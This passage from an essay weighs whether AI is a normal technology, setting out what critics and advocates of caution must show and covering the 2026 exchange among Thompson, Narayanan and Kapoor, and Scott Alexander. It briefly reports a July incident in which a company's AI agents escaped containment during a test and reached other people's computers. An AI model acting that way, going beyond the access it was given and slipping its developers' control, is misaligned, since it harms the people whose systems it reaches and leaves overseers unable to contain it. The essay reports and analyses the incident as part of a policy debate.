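- *Critics who find the arguments too general* need to show that AI has no unusual feature that makes catastrophe more likely or recovery harder.
- *Critics who worry about distraction* need to show that the same effort would prevent more harm elsewhere.
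- *Advocates of priority caution for AI* need to name such a feature, show that AI has it or soon will, and propose a precaution that is worth its cost.
- *People who want more caution about everything* need evidence that the default is too lax for most technologies, and not only for a few that did harm.

### The dispute in late 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that the fundamental question is whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that restricting who can obtain powerful AI is a brittle policy because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer *resilience*, which means spreading defences across society. But they warn that governments that fail to invest heavily in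 resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. The dispute had grown to include which precautions would work, as well as whether AI is exceptional.

Scott Alexander had already argued the opposite in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can rely on controlling systems whose goals differ from theirs, and that governments can safely give "speculative" risks a low priority. Amodei came closer to Alexander's view when he called in September for slower development, while LeCun, who expected gradual progress, was closer to Narayanan and Kapoor.

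The July attack happened during a test, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI does harm when people deploy it rather than when developers build it. They could answer that letting agents reach other people's computers already amounts to deployment, but then deployment can begin inside the laboratory, and precautions have to begin there too. The attack also suggests that control is harder in practice than they expected, since a leading company failed to contain its own agents. In their favour, the damage was limited and the remedies were mostly ordinary security measures.

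None of this made the arguments that would apply equally to electricity any sounder, or showed that a superhuman system would seek lasting power. The arguments changed less than their reception. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not joined the pause proposed in 2023, were both promising to admit outside evaluators. Their support made precautions easier to adopt, but it is weak evidence about the danger because executives also have commercial and political reasons to appear careful.
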